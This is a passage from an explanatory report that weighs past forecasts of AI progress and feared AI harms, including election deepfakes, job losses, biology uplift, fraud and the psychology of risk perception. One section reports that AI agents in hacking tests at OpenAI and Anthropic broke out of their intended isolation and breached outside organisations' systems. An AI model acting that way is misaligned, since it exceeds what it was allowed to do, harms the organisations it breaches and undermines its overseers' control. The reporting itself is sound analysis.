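Reviews that score large numbers of old technology forecasts avoid some of this selection. *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) found that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones and that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Forecasters were as likely to predict an event too early as too late.

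Amara's law could still hold despite that balance. If people expected things too early in the short run and too late in the long run, the two biases could cancel out. To test the law, a reviewer would have to report the direction of the error separately for near and far dates.

Computing may also be easier to forecast than other technologies. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. In Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?* (2002), a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communications. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why.

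Scores like these deserve only moderate trust. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser concluded that most past exercises reveal little about how well people can forecast decades ahead. The forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and their predictions were often too vague to check. Reviewers rarely compared the forecasts with those from a simple rule such as extrapolation, so a high score might only mean that the predictions were easy. Judges who know the outcome may also interpret vague predictions generously.

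Scoring can produce the pattern of Amara's law even when forecasters are unbiased. An event forecast for two years from now can arrive at most two years early, but it can arrive decades late, so the average error on near-term forecasts tends to look like overoptimism. A forecast for 30 years from now can miss by decades in either direction, but the only error someone can find after ten years is that the event came early, which looks like underestimation.

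This applies to some of the evidence on AI. In 2026 we can learn that a forecast of 2054 for a Millennium problem was too late, but not that it was too early. AI has already moved fast enough to show that the 2030 forecasts for FrontierMath were too low, but we can't confirm that any 2030 forecasts were too high until 2030. The olympiad question in the tournament has the same flaw. Forecasts for fixed dates that have now passed don't have it, so the scores for the end of 2025 are better evidence. They show a much smaller bias, though they also come from an unusually bullish group.

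### Test scores and practical use

People often reconcile forecasters' mixed record by saying that AI passes tests sooner than expected but becomes useful later than expected. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, says models are growing more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate that people with long timelines predict.

Some of the evidence supports him. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, made predictions for 2026 about two tasks in each of five areas, covering both practical and intellectual work. In each area, she chose one task she thought AI was 80% likely to be able to do by December and a harder one she put at 20%. She scored the predictions in August, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). By then, several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the year's mathematical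 olympiad, and others had finished Pokémon games without special training. But she knew of no case in which AI had organised a child's birthday party from start to finish, one of the tasks she had put at 80%, and AI clearly could not plan a 100-guest wedding.

Even so, Cotra judged that AI was roughly on track in practical organisation and was reaching her milestones as a whole 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Her software forecasts had seemed "much too conservative" within weeks. She warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI than a task like planning a real wedding, with a budget, difficult relatives and caterers who don't reply.

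The figures for commercial use contradict Patel's rule more directly. The 421 forecasters expected AI companies' revenue to reach $16 billion, and it reached nearly twice that. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling that, the upper end of the growth rates many respondents used, gives only $19.2 billion. LEAP's superforecasters later expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July.

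LEAP forecasters also seem to have underestimated how much AI would be used at work, but they overestimated how fast that use would grow. According to Todd, most expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues had shown them a baseline of 2%, so they seem to have expected use to double. A later version of the research behind that baseline put the figure for November 2024 at 4.1%, which means use grew by about 40%. The revised baseline was the midpoint of a range from 1.6% to 6.6%, so it is unclear which error was larger.

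AI has had only small effects on the whole economy so far, but Todd points out that most forecasters expected this. The effects are late only by the standard of those who promised a rapid transformation. Revenue measures what customers are willing to pay for AI, and a firm can spend a lot on it before reorganising its work enough to produce more.

The distinction between ability and use is most helpful for driverless cars and carbon capture, where companies must build expensive equipment and satisfy regulators. It is less helpful for software that people can open on a phone they already own, and it doesn't explain Simon's error about chess, which was purely about ability. Simon was guessing in 1958 with almost no record of progress, while today's forecasters have years of test scores and revenue figures and often err by expecting the trend to slow down. This difference in evidence may better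 explain much of the change.

### Short-run accuracy and existential risk

The tournament's most accurate forecasters did not share a view of existential risk, so their accuracy is not a reason to adopt a particular view. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy on the 38 questions and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

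Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions. The most and least accurate types of participant differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, and with so few questions, luck must have affected who scored best. Differences due to luck would not correlate with beliefs about risk, even if differences in skill did. Also, only a few of the questions were about AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may be little help in judging whether people can control a superhuman machine.

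Superforecasters also earned their reputation over much shorter periods. A 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But 2100 is more than 70 years away. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

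If 2030 arrives without an AI catastrophe, we will learn very little about which group is right. The tournament's superforecasters gave that outcome a 99.99% chance, and its AI experts gave it 99.65%. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should then favour the superforecasters by 50.1% to 49.9%.

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophe, and their accuracy bears on the long-run risk estimates. The tournament's superforecasters put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, but they more than quadrupled that estimate when they assumed that AI of general or transformative ability would arrive by 2070. Their low estimate therefore depended partly on expecting slow progress, and progress has so far been faster than they expected. This is a good reason to raise the estimate. But four times 0.38% is only about 1.5%, half the experts'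 3%. Most of the remaining gap must come from disagreement about how dangerous advanced AI would be, which benchmark scores cannot resolve.

The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. For one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

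## Which predicted harms arrived, and which did not?

Some of the best-known fears about AI have not come true so far. Deepfakes, realistic images, sound or video fabricated by AI, did not visibly decide any election in 2024, and AI has not caused mass unemployment. Other harms seem to have come sooner or grown larger than most people expected, including sexual deepfakes and AI agents that break into computer systems. These outcomes therefore don't show that people generally exaggerate near-term risk. The accuracy of these fears is also hard to judge, because most people who voiced them never said how likely the harm was or when it would happen.

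### Deepfakes in elections

Nearly half the world's population could vote in national elections in 2023 and 2024, and many prominent people warned that AI would disrupt these elections. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term global risk. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, as Jordi Calvet-Bademunt recounts for the free-expression group The Future of Free Speech.

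Much of the public was worried too. In a late summer 2024 survey of 9,720 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI*, 57% were extremely or very concerned that people seeking to influence the presidential election would use AI to create and spread false information. In *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025) found at least some worry among four out of five of the 1,000 Americans they surveyed.

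The people who told Pew they were concerned were right that AI would be used to mislead voters. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The bolder prediction was that such fakes would change election results. According to Calvet-Bademunt, the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had done so in several 2024 elections, including those in the UK and France.

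In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case in Wired magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. They found that 39 involved no intent to deceive. For example, one candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that hiring an actor or a video editor could have produced similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. In the United States, cheap fakes such as slowed-down footage were seven times as common as AI-generated ones.

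AI makes it much cheaper to produce thousands of different fakes, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that making false content was never the main difficulty. It also has to reach people, and those who seek it out mostly agree with it already. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay add that political persuasion of any kind has little effect. They cite a review of 40 field experiments on American general elections, which estimated the average effect of campaign contact and advertising at zero. In another study they cite, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

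Other researchers think it is too early to dismiss the fear. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) report in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* that their team tried to build a comprehensive archive of political AI use but found just 71 examples. They attribute the low number partly to platforms' advertising archives, which don't let researchers search for AI labels, and to political consultants, who sent them very little. A review of 78 known cases can't show how many others went unnoticed.

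The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body, gave a more alarming account in May 2025. It found incidents involving generative AI in 80% of the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, and classed 69% of them as harmful. However, CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* puts the total number of incidents at 215, or about four per country. IPIE also drew its cases from media reports, and journalists are more likely to report a malicious deepfake than a speech translated by AI. IPIE acknowledged that the effect on any one election is hard to measure.

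*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by starting from ordinary posts. The researchers ran a detector over images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit and flagged 5.9% of the images as deepfakes. Most were harmless or had nothing to do with politics, and politically harmful ones received only 0.1% of all views on X. In a test, the detector missed 22% of fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of real images, but correcting for both errors raises the estimated share of deepfakes only to about 6.6%. More worryingly, realistic fabrications were rarer but drew more views than most other political deepfakes.

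The American midterms of November 2026 involved far more AI. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by early October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found over $137 million in spending on AI-generated ads, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) gives a final estimate of at least $187 million. More than 90% of that supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists told KPBS that the ads had not made a memorable difference, but their impressions are weak evidence, since a candidate can lose despite an effective ad. Many of the ads were obvious caricatures, such as one showing a Senate candidate hiding in a Trojan horse.

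The fear that deepfakes would decide the 2024 elections was probably exaggerated. These studies provide less evidence on whether deepfakes damage trust in genuine recordings, which politicians can now dismiss as fake. The fear has persisted since those elections. KPBS reports that about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the 2026 midterms.

### Jobs

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With the help of AI researchers, they judged which of 70 occupations machines could take over, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations. They were estimating only what machines would be technically able to do, though many people read the figure as a prediction of how many jobs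 would disappear.

American employers had over 20 million more people on their payrolls in 2025 than in 2013. Any prediction that half of all jobs would vanish within a decade was badly wrong, though Frey and Osborne's two decades do not end until 2033. The public was more cautious. In a 2015 Pew survey, 65% of Americans expected robots and computers to do much of the work then done by people within 50 years, but 80% thought their own job would still exist at the end of that period.

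In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. If hospitals had followed his advice, they would now be short of radiologists, so an exaggerated warning can do harm.

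The strongest evidence that AI is reducing employment concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of widespread job displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. The gap had been 15% a year earlier.

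The 19% is how far employment in the exposed group fell behind employment in the comparison group, not the share of jobs lost. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, reports that employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group after November 2022 and grew by about 10% in the comparison group. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%, and nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the comparison group.

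AI may not be the main cause of the gap. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study came out in 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening well after rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for exposure to rate rises or leave out technology firms. The gap is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and that national surveys show smaller gaps than their payroll data.

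The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. The effects are therefore less likely to come from an error in one company's payroll data, but that doesn't show that AI is responsible. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes this research as still in its "first inning".

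The fear of mass unemployment by the mid-2020s was exaggerated, but the fear that AI would make it harder to start a career may have been justified. This second harm is easy to miss because employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying off those they had, and layoff counts don't include people who were never hired. Many Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, and it is too early to tell whether they are right.

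### Help for novices in biology

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that within two to three years AI might let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks by supplying the knowledge they lack. Specialists seem to have worried about this more than the public, whose main concerns in polls are closer to daily life, such as jobs, hacking and politics.

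A trial that began two years later tested part of Amodei's warning. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the laboratory work.

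Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, so AI gave no significant advantage on the main outcome. But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had succeeded, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

The rest of the results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% kept cells growing, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI hindered people, to 2.62 times. They chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves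 less weight than the main result.

People without access to AI thought more highly of it than those who had it. Over the eight weeks, the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. If the same is true outside the laboratory, people who have never tried AI on a difficult practical task may overestimate how much it would help an amateur.

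If Amodei's warning meant that ordinary novices could do this work by mid-2025, it was overstated. But his three-year forecast ran until July 2026, and the trial doesn't cover models released after mid-2025. It also doesn't cover people with training, who might get more out of AI because they can spot its mistakes.

### AI agents that broke into other organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured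 tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported.

Safety researchers had warned for years that capable systems might pursue a goal in ways nobody had authorised. Few said when this would happen, so it is hard to prove that the incidents came early. The best available comparison is the German survey from early 2023, in which experts thought it unlikely that humans would lose control of AI within ten years, while the public thought it slightly likely. The incidents fit the public's answer better than the experts', although an intrusion that engineers can stop is much less serious than a permanent loss of control.

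Both companies had been testing the systems' ability to hack, and mistakes in setting up the tests contributed to at least Anthropic's incidents. These mistakes are still a concern because people will also make them when setting up more capable agents. The reported damage was far below the 50 deaths or $100 billion in LEAP's question about a serious accident.

### Sexual deepfakes

Most of the early victims of deepfakes were women whose faces were put into pornography, though public debate long concentrated on politicians. For *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. Making a convincing deepfake still took some skill then.

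Apps have since removed the need for skill to make deepfakes. In a 2025 survey of Americans aged 13 to 20 by Thorn, a child-protection charity, about one in 17 said that somebody had made a deepfake nude of them. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Some of the images didn't show real people, so the estimate isn't a count of victims.

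Kapoor and Narayanan think the fear about elections was exaggerated, but they list sexual images made without consent among the real dangers of the same technology. A political deepfake has to change the minds of many people to work, and most of them have already chosen a side, whereas a sexual deepfake can humiliate its victim even if only a few classmates see it and all of them know it is fake.

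Most people seem to have underestimated this danger, but the evidence is indirect. No well-known survey asked people beforehand how common such images would become, but politicians and pollsters gave more attention in 2024 to the harm that turned out smaller.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed by how quickly people confided in a program that mostly turned their own statements into questions. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that users might come to rely emotionally on its GPT-4o model. In Pew's surveys that year, American adults were much more likely than experts to be highly concerned that AI would lead to less connection between people.

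In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition of attachment, and outsiders can't check it. Parents of teenagers who died by suicide have also sued OpenAI and another chatbot company, Character.AI. Their claims are allegations, and the lawsuits don't measure how common such harm is.

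It is harder to show that chatbots make people worse off. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks in 2025. Those who spent more time on it reported more loneliness and dependence. But participants chose how long to spend, and lonely people may use chatbots more.

Attachment to chatbots has harmed some users within a few years of ChatGPT's release. Nobody knows how much of this attachment is harmful, so we can't yet say whether the public was too concerned or not concerned enough. Experts were less concerned than the public, and their position looks harder to defend now than it did in 2024.

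### Fraud

Total fraud losses have risen about as fast as some forecasters feared, but investigators can attribute only a small part of them to AI. Deloitte's Center for Financial Services predicted in 2024 that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. At a steady growth rate, losses would reach about $22 billion in 2025. Americans reported $20.877 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI that year, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Fraud alone accounted for $17.7 billion of this, HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports.

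The FBI's 2025 report was the first to devote a section to AI. It recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints and losses of $893 million.

| Losses reported to the FBI, 2025 | All | Linked to AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Total losses | $20.877 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |

According to the FBI, the AI total is slightly below the $929 million that Americans lost to romance and confidence scams. The AI figure is probably an undercount. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau thinks so, and a victim who falls for a cloned voice may never learn that AI produced it. But AI-related losses would have to be about six times the recorded figure to explain even half of the roughly $10.6 billion growth in reported losses between 2022 and 2025.

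The Consumer Federation of America tries to account for unreported crimes, and its estimates are higher. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports the Federation's figures as $148.2 billion for all online scams and crimes and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. Both are about seven times the FBI's figures. The Federation seems to have applied much the same multiplier to each. If so, its estimate is not independent evidence of how much fraud involves AI.

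AI-assisted fraud is a present harm, but fears that it already drives most fraud seem exaggerated. Individual criminals can use AI without waiting for a company to reorganise, so one might have expected AI-assisted fraud to spread faster. Perhaps it has, and victims can't tell that AI was used. Or, as with political misinformation, the old methods may already have worked well enough.

Future figures will allow a better test, because forecasters have made numerical predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects Americans to report losses of $31 billion in 2026 and $70 billion in 2031. If progress is slow, the forecast for 2031 is $46 billion. These are also forecasts of total losses, so even an accurate one would not show that AI caused the increase.

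### Harms that warnings may have prevented

A harm may fail to arrive because people were warned about it. The Irish Times' *‘Really scary territory’* (2025) reports that officials at the FBI and other American agencies publicly warned about deceptive uses of AI before the 2024 election. According to R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process*, 20 states also had laws on AI-generated election misinformation, and 15 of those laws dated from 2024.

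When prevention is possible, the absence of harm is weak evidence that the fear was exaggerated. Suppose Anna thought there was a 40% chance that deepfakes would seriously disrupt an election if nobody acted, but only a 10% chance if governments and platforms responded. Ben thought the chance was at most 1% either way. Governments and platforms then respond, and no serious disruption occurs. Anna had given that outcome a 90% chance and Ben at least 99%, so it favours Ben's view by odds of only 1.1 to 1.

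Anyone defending a failed prediction can say that the warning prevented the harm, so this argument needs some evidence that precautions changed what people did. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a little. It finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate rather than attack one, to reduce legal and reputational risks. This differs from Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation and suggests that laws and public disapproval may have restrained people who had the tools to deceive.

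A better test is what happens when the precautions are gone. The Trump administration dismantled the federal teams behind the 2024 warnings, and spending on AI-generated ads then soared. This had no obvious effect on the midterms, which counts against the idea that those teams had been preventing a disaster. The test is imperfect because about 30 states had laws on deepfakes in campaign ads by then.

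In the biology trial, Hong and colleagues used models without the safety filters that companies normally add, so those filters can't be the reason so few novices succeeded. This kind of experiment is more informative than waiting to see whether an attack happens. If no attack happens, that could be because AI is little help, because safeguards work, or because almost nobody wants to commit one.

### Late effects and a biased sample

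Some predicted harms may still arrive, only later than expected. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, agree that AI did not have the catastrophic effects on the 2024 elections that some people feared, but warn against mistaking this for stability. The strategist Brendan Steinhauser told KPBS that by 2028 viewers will be unable to tell AI-made ads from others. Similar warnings about AI misinformation preceded the 2020 election and followed the release of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023, and the predicted flood did not come. It is reasonable to keep watching for a danger as the technology improves, but forecasters who keep postponing it should at some point lower their estimate of the risk.

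As with forecasts of AI's abilities, people mostly remember the bold predictions that failed, such as Hinton's about radiologists. We find false alarms by looking through old predictions for things that did not happen, but we find surprises by starting from a harm, such as sexual deepfakes, and looking for anyone who predicted it. We can't work out what share of fears were exaggerated by counting the two together. We would need a list of dated predictions drawn up before anyone knew the outcomes.

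The verdicts below are therefore judgements about individual cases, and most could change as evidence comes in.

| Feared harm | Outcome by late 2026 | Was the fear too high or too low? |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes decide the 2024 elections | Many fakes, but no good evidence that they changed a result | Probably too high |
| Deepfakes erode trust in genuine recordings | Counts of deepfakes do not measure it | Cannot be judged |
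| Automation removes about half of jobs within a decade | Employment grew | Too high |
| AI replaces radiologists within five to ten years | Demand for radiologists grew | Too high |
| AI makes it harder for young people to find work | A 19% employment gap in exposed occupations, cause disputed | Cannot be judged yet |
| AI lets novices do dangerous laboratory work by mid-2025 | No significant advantage in one small trial | Probably too high for mid-2025 models, unknown for later ones |
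| AI agents break into outside organisations | Several incidents in 2026, with limited damage | Probably too low, especially among experts |
| Sexual deepfakes become common | Widespread, including among teenagers | Probably too low |
| People become emotionally dependent on chatbots | Perhaps a million or more users show signs of attachment | Cannot be judged, though experts may have worried too little |
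| AI drives most fraud | 4.3% of reported cybercrime losses, probably an undercount | Probably too high so far |

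## Why can near and vivid dangers seem larger than they are?

People tend to overestimate dangers that are easy to picture, that frighten them or that come from something they dislike. A fake video of a president is easy to picture, which may help explain the alarm about deepfakes before the 2024 elections. Psychologists have studied these tendencies since the 1970s, mostly with hazards such as tornadoes and nuclear power, and much less with AI. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, which covers 64 studies, finds little systematic research on how people form their views of AI's risks.

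Distant dangers can be vivid, like the robot takeovers in films, so the same tendencies could make people overestimate long-term risks too.

### Availability

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in *Availability* (1973) that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names, made up of either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. Of the 99 people asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

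*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) points out that this mental shortcut, the availability heuristic, is not itself a bias. Common things are usually easier to remember, but the shortcut misleads people when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes examples memorable.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues looked for this error in judgements about death. They showed 106 pairs of causes of death to 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. For each pair, participants said which cause was more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year, and how many times more likely. The table compares some of the students' average answers (geometric means) with the death statistics.

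| Pair | Statistics | Students' average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strokes and all accidents | Strokes killed 1.85 times as many | Accidents kill 25 times as many |
| Asthma and tornadoes | Asthma killed 21 times as many | Tornadoes kill about 3 times as many |
| Lightning and botulism | Lightning killed 52 times as many | Botulism kills about 3 times as many |
| Car accidents and diabetes | Car accidents killed 1.4 times as many | Car accidents kill 356 times as many |

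The League's members, whom the researchers considered among the best-informed people in town, picked the right cause 77% of the time, compared with 71% for the students. In a later experiment, warning people about the bias did not help them correct it.

Lichtenstein and colleagues also found that people generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, probably because people who are unsure of a number avoid extreme answers. If people judge AI the same way, they will tend to overestimate its least likely dangers, whether dull or dramatic. Catastrophe within a few years may well be one of these.

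In *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, Park, Kim and Moon (2025) cite research in which public fear of self-driving cars rose and fell with the number of reported accidents. Availability predicts this pattern, but more accidents are also a good reason to be more afraid. To show a bias, researchers would have to find that fear rose even when the accident rate per mile did not.

Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe, so people have to imagine one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasters have no reference class for such an event, meaning no set of similar past events whose frequency they could use to estimate its probability. How easily people can imagine a catastrophe may therefore affect their sense of the danger more for AI than for tornadoes.

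*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the most direct test. Participants read stories in which AI harmed either identifiable victims or groups of people. The type of victim seemed to affect concern only by changing how vivid readers found the story. However, the researchers measured vividness rather than controlling it, so people who were already worried may have found the stories more vivid. The post also reports that stories about groups were more vivid, but confusingly says this agrees with earlier research in which single victims moved people more.

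*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* measured probability estimates rather than concern. The average estimate among 89 people rose by six percentage points after the Harvard event on AI risk. Since 54 of them did not change their answer, the other 35 must have moved up by about 15 points on average. People who knew least about the subject raised their estimates most, although they had started with much the same estimates as everyone else. The event may have given them a scenario they had never pictured or good arguments they had never heard. The results fit both explanations, so the evidence that availability inflates estimates of AI risk is direct but weak.

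### Affect

*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as the quick feeling that something is good or bad. *Affect Risk and Decision Making* argues that people often consult this feeling because it is easier than weighing the pros and cons. They then tend to see a technology they like as useful and safe, and one they dislike as useless and dangerous. But one might expect useful technologies to be riskier on average, because people have little reason to tolerate a dangerous technology that is useless.

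*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested this idea. In the first, the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit was stronger when people judged hazards under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis. In the second, the researchers gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. People who learned only that a technology was very beneficial tended to rate it as less risky, as the researchers had predicted.

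The correlation in the second experiment was −0.74, but the confidence interval was wide (−0.92 to −0.30). *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* describes two larger replications that again found a strong inverse relationship for all three technologies, although not every piece of information had the predicted effect.

People's judgments of AI show the same relationship. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found a correlation of −0.52 between AI's perceived risks and benefits, and Brauner and colleagues found an inverse link among both experts and the public. This doesn't prove that feelings cause the link. A self-driving car that rarely crashes is both safer and more useful than one that often does, so an unemotional person could give the same answers.

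Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies and teaches decision-making, asked people about 16 concerns about AI, including job losses and plagiarism. One statistical factor dominated the answers, so people who worried more about one danger tended to worry more about the rest. A general dislike of AI would produce this result, as would a belief that AI will soon be very powerful or a habit of choosing high numbers on questionnaires.

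*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), a study of AI systems that help people make decisions, found that people who felt more warmth towards a system saw more risk in it, once the researchers had accounted for how human it seemed and how far people trusted its competence. The affect heuristic predicts the opposite. The effect was small, but it suggests that liking an AI system is different from feeling safe with it. A better test would repeat Finucane's second experiment with AI, telling people only about its benefits and checking whether they then lower their estimates of its dangers.

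If affect shapes these judgements, it wouldn't necessarily inflate near-term risks more than long-term ones. Someone who dislikes AI would overestimate both, and an enthusiast would underestimate them. Experts could underestimate the risks, since they expect far more personal benefit from AI than the public does.

### Dread and the unknown

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues wanted to know which features of a hazard make it seem risky. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), they had people rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists these as:

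- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether the effect is immediate
- whether those exposed understand the risk
- whether scientists understand it
- whether people can control it
- whether it is new
- whether it kills people one at a time or many at once
- whether people dread it
- how severe the consequences are

Psychometric studies, which statistically analyze people's ratings of hazards, have repeatedly found that the rated characteristics fall into groups. The "dread" group covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, involuntary, deadly and able to kill many people at once. The "unknown" group covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to take effect. A third factor is the number of people exposed.

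Nuclear power scored high on both dread and the unknown. In Slovic's studies, experts ranked it 20th in risk out of 30 items, while members of the League of Women Voters ranked it first. Yet the League's members also thought it killed the fewest people of any item in an average year. They were thinking of an exceptionally bad year, when they expected roughly a hundred times as many deaths. The name alone may trigger dread. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* reports a study in which people supported nuclear power more when they saw only the risk figures, without knowing which technology the figures described.

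Later research supports the role of dread better than that of the unknown. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. A dread-like component correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk, but newness and lack of knowledge did not form a clear second group. *Public health crisis as a stress test* also found that the nine ratings did not always fall into the two groups when Americans judged COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them.

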